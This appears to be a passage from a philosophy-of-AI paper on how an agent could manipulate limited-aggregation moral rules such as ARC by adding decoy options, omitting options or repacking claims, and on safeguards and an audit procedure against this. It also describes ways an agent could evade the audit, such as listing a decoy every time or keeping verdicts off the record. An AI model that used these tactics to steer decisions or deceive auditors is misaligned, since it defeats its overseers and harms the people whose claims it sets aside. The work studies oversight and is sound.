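The same test removes the protection that ARC was supposed to provide. Suppose an agent can save a dying person or cure a million headaches, and would do nothing if it could not cure the headaches. Curing them is plainly better than doing nothing, so under the test the agent may let the person die because it was never going to save her. The test also fails for an agent that follows ARC faithfully and faces A, B and C. Without C it would choose B, and C beats B, so it may cure the headaches. A and B pass in the same way, so the test permits all three options, as Brown's rule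 does.

The trolley case differs because the worse alternative loosens a restriction on harming the man, so we can reasonably ignore that alternative unless the agent would have taken it. The chance to save a life tightens a restriction, and an agent should not escape that restriction by being unwilling to save anyone.

Pummer considers another principle that may fit decoys better. Suppose a trolley threatens ten people. Turning it would save five of them and kill the man, while hurling him would save the other five and paralyse him. On this principle, if he prefers to be hurled, the good of the first five helps to justify hurling him, even though this saves the other five instead. One might object that people's own good cannot help to justify leaving them to die, although Pummer is not sure that there is such a constraint.

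A decoy uses the dying person's claim in a similar way, to help justify choosing P over Q, although she dies under both. If her claim may not be used to benefit other people like this, the headaches should be irrelevant only in comparisons with saving her. Mann understands respect this way, and on this view Q beats P. But the principle against using a person's claim in this way also counts against Mann's rule for cycles, under which the agent chooses B over C because A is available.

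The cycle remains difficult even if an auditor can prove that the agent added A solely to stop the headaches from counting. In the choice between P and Q, the auditor can leave the rescue on the menu but ignore it when comparing P with Q. Q wins, and this does not slight the dying person, because Q's 999 prevented injuries outweigh her claim even without the headaches. But if the agent started with B and C, ignoring A would mean curing headaches while someone dies whom the agent could save. Choosing B would give the agent the verdict it wanted. Choosing A would avoid both results, but 100 serious injuries outweigh one death.

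If the rescue is real, B seems the best of these answers. The dying person had no part in the manipulation, and her claim is as strong as if the agent had found her by honest search. The auditor would then have to penalise the agent without changing whom it helps, or a designer would have to restrict who may write the menu.

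## Choosing safeguards and testing them

Restricting who may write the menu is one of several safeguards a designer could choose, and the table compares six. It covers only manipulations that use a losing option or a change of packaging, because no rule can select a winning option that is missing from the menu. "Works" means the agent can still change the verdict with that manipulation.

| Safeguard | Leaving out a losing option | Adding a losing option | Repacking different people's claims | Destroying a losing option | Main cost |
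|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC applied to everything feasible | Breaks the rule | Blocked, unless the agent makes a new option possible | Blocked, if the menu contains every packing | Works | No agent can list everything |
| ARC on a menu that someone else freezes | Blocked for the agent | Blocked for the agent | Blocked for the agent | Blocked while the frozen menu stays in force | Good options may be missing |
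| Mann's rule, with claims measured pair by pair | Works in cycles | Works if it creates or changes a cycle | Works | Works in cycles | Relies on a disputed way of choosing from cycles |
| Menu-contingent utilitarianism | Works if it changes someone's best or worst level | Works if it changes someone's best or worst level | Blocked if nobody's best or worst level changes | Works if it changes someone's best or worst level | A headache can weigh as much as a death |
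| Full aggregation | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Headaches outweigh a life |
| Leximin over well-being levels | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | A tiny gain for the worst off outweighs large gains for many |

A designer can combine some of these safeguards with measures from earlier sections. The dominated-option filter removes some decoys, and applying the rule to whole plans stops an agent from gaining permissions by destroying options.

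### Applying the rule to everything feasible

If ARC applies to everything the agent could do, an agent that overlooks a rescue and cures headaches instead has misapplied the rule, whether or not it meant to. Calculating correctly from the options it listed doesn't excuse the mistake.

Nobody can list every option, since twenty patients with three possible treatments each already give about 3.5 billion. But the agent doesn't need the whole list to find out whether headaches count. If a death has a strength of 100, an injury 10 and a headache 0.1, and the cut-off is a hundredth, the agent only has to find out whether another option would satisfy a claim stronger than 10. One such option is enough to rule headaches out, but the agent can't conclude that none exists just because it hasn't found one. The specification therefore has to say where the agent must look and for how long, and it should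 have the agent look for the strongest claims first.

The agent also can't discard losing options as it searches, because even an honest agent that did so would choose wrongly in some cases. Suppose it first compares P (preventing 1,000 injuries) with Q (preventing 999 injuries and curing a million headaches), and discards P. It then finds A (saving one life) and chooses Q over it by 9,990 to 100. On the full menu, however, ARC with global relevance requires P.

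Applying the rule to every feasible option can also make a decoy's effect permanent. An agent with the resources to cure a million headaches could almost always help someone with a claim above 10 instead. Under global relevance, the headaches would then hardly ever count, even in a choice between P and Q. The agent could no longer exclude them by adding an option, but only because the rule would already exclude them. This safeguard therefore makes more sense with binary relevance, which still counts the headaches when comparing P with Q.

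### Letting someone else write the menu

A hospital board could give the agent a fixed list of options. This would move the power to hide or invent options from the agent to the board, which could then get any result it liked in the cycle of A, B (preventing 100 injuries) and C (curing a million headaches). That may still be an improvement, because people can hold a board to account, and a board that writes one list for many decisions will find it hard to tailor the list to each.

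Letting a person choose from a menu that the agent wrote offers much less protection. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers offered 106 people either $6 or a Cross pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When the researchers offered 115 other people an unattractive second pen as well, 46 per cent took the Cross pen and 2 per cent took the unattractive one. An agent could similarly add an unattractive option to steer its supervisor towards another.

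Freezing the menu also excludes options nobody thought of in time, such as the added options that human judges often chose in the experiment by Choi and colleagues.

One compromise is to let the agent propose options after the freeze, but to compare each one only with the winner from the frozen menu. A late option that loses then changes nothing. For example, if Q wins from a frozen menu of P and Q, proposing A afterwards has no effect. But if B wins from a frozen menu of A and B, and the agent then proposes C, C beats B. The agent ends up curing headaches while someone it could have saved dies.

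The designer could prevent this by accepting a late option only if no option on the frozen menu beats it. C would then fail because A beats it. However, if the frozen menu contained A and C, this test would also exclude B, and the agent would save one life instead of preventing 100 serious injuries. That loss seems acceptable if the designer trusts the board more than the agent.

### Permitting only limited menu-dependence

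Instead of controlling the menu, a designer can limit how the rule responds to it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, consider a social planner who ranks options using people's preferences, including their preferences between lotteries. They start from five axioms:

- *Rationality*: on each menu, the planner's ranking satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory.
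- *Strong Pareto*: if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, so does the planner. If someone also strictly prefers it, the planner does too.
- *Anonymity*: swapping preferences between people does not change the ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking depends only on people's preferences among the options on the menu.
- *Menu independence*: removing options does not change how the planner ranks the rest.

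No rule satisfies all five axioms. Peitler and Schlag therefore weaken the last one, requiring the ranking to stay the same only when the planner removes comparable options. An option is comparable to the rest of the menu if each person would be indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options. This means it gives nobody a better outcome than her best among the others, or a worse one than her worst.

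Exactly one rule satisfies the revised axioms if there are at least 2*n* + 4 conceivable options for *n* people. Peitler and Schlag call it menu-contingent utilitarianism. Each option scores (*u* − *l*)/(*h* − *l*) for each person, where *u* is her utility from that option and *h* and *l* are her highest and lowest utilities on the menu. Her best outcome therefore scores 1 and her worst scores 0. If she is indifferent among all the options, they all score 0 for her. The planner chooses the option with the highest total score across everyone.

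The impossibility result doesn't require the designer of an ARC-like rule to accept menu-dependence, because it concerns a planner who knows people's preferences but has no common scale for comparing their well-being. ARC assumes such a scale, and full aggregation is menu-independent when there is one.

Menu-contingent utilitarianism would be a poor replacement for ARC. Suppose an agent can either save a dying person or cure two people's headaches, where death is scored at 0, a headache at 99 and full health at 100.

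| Menu | Score for saving the life | Score for curing the headaches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the life, or cure two headaches | 1 | 2 | Cure the headaches |
| The same options, plus letting all three people die | 2.98 | 2 | Save the life |

On the shorter menu, each of the two people has only a headache at stake, so curing it scores as much as saving a life. The rule gives a headache a small score only if the menu includes an option in which these people die. An agent that wants to cure the headaches can therefore leave that option out, and hardly anyone would notice or object. With more than 100 headaches, the rule favors curing them on either menu.

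A designer could keep ARC and borrow only the weaker axiom. The axiom would prevent the verdict from changing when the agent adds 99 partial rescues of a dying patient or 19 ways of dividing a drug, because these options keep everyone within the range of outcomes they already faced. The verdict could still change when the agent adds A to P and Q, because the dying person could not have survived without A. The axiom therefore blocks decoys that split a claim but not those that introduce a new claimant. This fits ARC's rationale fairly well, since Voorhoeve thinks the agent should respond to a new claimant, but the agent could still use the most straightforward decoy.

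Peitler and Schlag also consider a rule that keeps menu independence and instead weakens the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The planner takes each person's best and worst outcomes from all conceivable options in the context, not just those on the menu. If everyone could conceivably die or be in full health, a headache counts for a hundredth of a death on every menu. But someone has to decide what is conceivable, and an agent that decided this could change the weights again. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each case can justify almost any choice. They recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining and the context-based rule for policy.

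### Giving up menu-dependence

Under full aggregation, no decoy or omission can change how A compares with C. But the headaches always outweigh the death, by 100,000 to 100, so the agent can let the person die without manipulating anything.

A designer might look for a fixed ranking that stops trivial claims from outweighing a grave one but still lets serious claims add up. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, show that there is little room for one. They illustrate the proof with the following numbers:

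1. Suppose it is always an improvement to raise one of the worst-off people by at least 2 units at a cost of at most 1 unit to each of the best-off people, however many of them there are.
2. Start with 100 people at 0 and 400 people at 200. Raise one poor person to 3 and take 1 unit from each of the 400, then do the same for each of the other poor people. After 100 improvements, 100 people are at 3 and 400 are at 100.
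3. Now consider just five people. Suppose it is better for one to be at 0 and four at 200 than for one to be at 3 and four at 100, because the four gain so much and the one loses so little.
4. Copying this group 100 times produces the two populations in step 2. If copying everyone does not affect which outcome is better, the starting point is better than the end point.
5. But the end point came from the starting point by a series of improvements, so the judgements form a cycle.

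Step 1 gives priority only to the worst off, and only over the best off, so it is a much weaker protection than limited aggregation normally offers. Fleurbaey and two colleagues prove a similar result for rules that determine which options are permitted. If such a rule always permits at least one option and satisfies contraction consistency, it cannot combine this kind of protection with this kind of aggregation, even if it protects the worst off only in choices between two options. Two of the three think any adequate rule must satisfy contraction consistency, and the third disagrees.

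One safeguard is to use a ranking that can change when the population is duplicated. The geometric Gini ranking gives the best-off person's well-being a weight of 1, the next person's a weight of 2, the next a weight of 4, and so on. It ranks outcomes independently of the menu and satisfies both the priority and the aggregation conditions. But suppose an agent decides for two identical villages of two people each. If it decides for each village separately, it prefers well-being levels of 3 and 10 to levels of 5 and 5, by 16 to 15. If it decides for both villages at once, it prefers giving everyone 5, by 75 to 66. An agent that can merge or split decisions could therefore change the verdict without changing the list of options.

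Giving any gain below a fixed line priority over any gain above it also avoids the impossibility.

### Leximin over levels and over complaints

Leximin protects the worst off without these safeguards. It selects the option whose worst-off person is best off, breaking ties by comparing the next worst off, and so on. Because it depends only on how well off people are, it ranks any two outcomes the same way on every menu. Merging decisions about different people does not change its results either.

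An example from Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* shows the drawback of leximin. A council can either improve a park where Bob walks his dog or remove a wall that blocks the view from Ann's house. Improving the park would leave Ann at level 49 and Bob at 52, while removing the wall would leave Ann at 79 and Bob at 48. Leximin selects the park because the worse-off person would then be at 49 instead of 48. Ann misses out on 30 units so that Bob can have 4 more. Leximin would still select the park if a million people were in Ann's position. Nebel and Stefansson say in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* that most contemporary theorists of distribution find leximin implausibly extreme.

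T. M. Scanlon responded by considering what each person stands to lose as well as how badly off she would be. On the Complaint Model, which developed from his arguments, a person's complaint against an option grows with how much she loses relative to the option that is best for her. The agent minimizes the largest complaint, then the next largest, and so on. On this model, the council would remove the wall, because Ann's complaint against the park is larger than Bob's complaint against removing the wall.

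But this brings back menu-dependence, because the size of a complaint depends on what else the agent could have done. Voorhoeve gives three distributions, in units that already reflect that gains matter more to people who are worse off. The last two columns show each person's complaint, measured from the best level available to her.

| Distribution | Ann | Bob | Charlize | Largest complaint with all three available | Largest complaint without V |
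|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | not available |
| VI | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| VII | 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

When V, VI and VII are all available, the agent chooses VI. Without V, Ann could not have reached 8, so her complaint against VII falls from 3.5 to 1.5 and the agent chooses VII. An agent that favoured Charlize could therefore raise her from 5 to 7 by leaving out V, which it would not have chosen anyway. Leximin over levels selects VI with or without V.

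Removing dominated options would not help, because V is the best option for Ann. Gulko and Leung point out, for one person facing several possible states of the world, that adding a dominated option never changes a shortfall from the best outcome but can change a distance from the worst. The same holds across people, so a designer using complaints should measure them from the best level. The agent could still manipulate the rule, but it would need a decoy that is good for somebody.

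A rule that satisfies the strongest claim first has the same weakness when people can end up at three or more levels, because it also needs a baseline.

Voorhoeve argues that changing from VI to VII is not irrational if losses matter morally. He calls the need to compare all feasible options at once merely inconvenient, which seems fair for a person choosing in good faith. But an agent that creates its own options can exploit this need to change the outcome.

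### Omission under a fixed ranking

Even a menu-independent rule can't select an option that the agent leaves out. Full aggregation ranks C above B and B above A. Leximin over levels reverses this ranking, because the dying person is the worst off unless the agent chooses A, and the injured people come next. So under leximin, an agent that leaves out A will prevent the injuries and let the person die.

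The agent can't reverse the ranking of two options that are both on the menu. To cure the headaches under leximin, it has to leave out both A and B, whereas under ARC it only has to leave out A. The same limit applies to packing. An agent can put its customer's medicine on the truck that will win anyway, but it gains from this only if it leaves out a better way of loading the trucks.

This makes a fixed ranking much easier to audit. If an auditor finds one feasible option that ranks above the agent's choice, the choice was wrong, whatever else is missing from the menu. And if the agent compared B with C, the auditor can check that comparison without knowing about A. Neither check is reliable under ARC unless the auditor knows what else was on the menu.

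### An audit procedure

An auditor who suspects manipulation needs a separate calculation of what the rule requires, so that the agent's arithmetic is not the only evidence. The audit then has four parts:

1. While the agent works, record where each option came from.
2. Before deployment, give the agent pairs of menus that differ by one option, and compare its answers.
3. After a decision, restore the options that the agent omitted and recalculate.
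4. Remove the losing options and recalculate.

Mann's examples supply pairs of menus for the second part, such as P and Q with and without A, or a life and a million headaches with and without an option in which everyone dies. The agent's choice should sometimes change between menus. ARC with global relevance requires Q from the shorter menu and P from the longer one, so the auditor has to compare each answer with what the rule requires on that menu. It also helps to ask the agent how well off each person would be under each option. Adding A does not affect what happens to anyone under P or Q, so its estimates for those two options should not change. If they do, the agent's sensitivity to the menu is distorting the verdict.

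The auditor should examine the estimates for every option, even if the agent never picks the added one. In the traffic simulations of *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), adding an inferior third road made the road that was better than it in every respect more attractive, even though only 1 or 2 per cent of travellers took the third road in two of the three settings.

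An added option can also change the order of the list. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that some models choose almost entirely by position, and that the size and direction of the effect differ between models. Among the human participants, the effect was about 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. The auditor should therefore shuffle the options and repeat each pair many times.

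The auditor should also fix the hypotheses and the analysis in advance, as Rajput and colleagues did for Jev, since a long list of menus will produce some differences by chance. Coarse outputs can hide or exaggerate a shift. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, so if it rounds to the nearest step, a reported 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that adding or removing a tool can change how a system chooses among the unchanged tools, so the auditor should repeat the test after every such update.

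Paired menus show how an agent reacts to a decoy, but not whether it would write one. To test that, the auditor can let the agent write its own menus for a pair of tasks, one in which Q includes the million headaches and one in which it doesn't. Without the headaches, P wins whether or not A is on the menu, so an agent that benefits from P gains nothing by adding A. If such an agent lists A much more often when the headaches are present, A's effect on the verdict is a likely reason. The headaches may instead have prompted the agent to think about more patients, but the auditor can check this by repeating the tasks with an agent that benefits from Q. An agent that recognises the test can still defeat it by listing A every time.

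An auditor other than the agent has to search for omitted options and confirm that they were feasible when the agent decided. The auditor should first restore all of them together, because restoring them one at a time can miss a change in the verdict. Suppose the agent considered only Q. If the auditor restores only P, Q still wins by 109,990 to 10,000, and if the auditor restores only A, Q still wins by 9,990 to 100. If the auditor restores both, P wins by 10,000 to 9,990. The auditor should then try smaller sets only to find out which omissions made the difference. A changed verdict proves that the omissions mattered, but not that the agent made them on purpose. Even if the verdict stays the same, options that the auditor also missed might have changed it.

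An auditor can find possible decoys by removing losing options one at a time and recalculating the verdict. If the agent chose P from a menu of A, P and Q, and removing A changes the verdict to Q, the auditor should ask how A got onto the menu. The agent may well have discovered A honestly, and under ARC the verdict is supposed to change with the menu. The test can also miss decoys if the agent adds two. If two options would each save a different dying patient, removing either one changes nothing because the other still makes the headaches irrelevant. The auditor can solve this by removing options in groups, and the most useful group is probably the options that the agent added after it first calculated a verdict.

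To identify that group, the auditor needs the record of where the options came from. For each option, the record should show who or what proposed it, when, in response to which search, and what evidence led the agent to judge it feasible. It should also include every provisional verdict and any options that expired or that the agent discarded. The record should be stored in a system the agent cannot edit, although the agent might still work out a verdict without writing it down.

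A record of many decisions can expose a pattern that no single decision would. One example is the agent that searches for a patient to save only when its favoured group would benefit from P. Restoring and removing options in any one case would reveal nothing about its motive, but the record would show that it never searched when finding someone would have hurt that group. The record would not show whether the agent planned this or picked up the habit in training. Either way, the designer could have a separate process decide when the agent must search.
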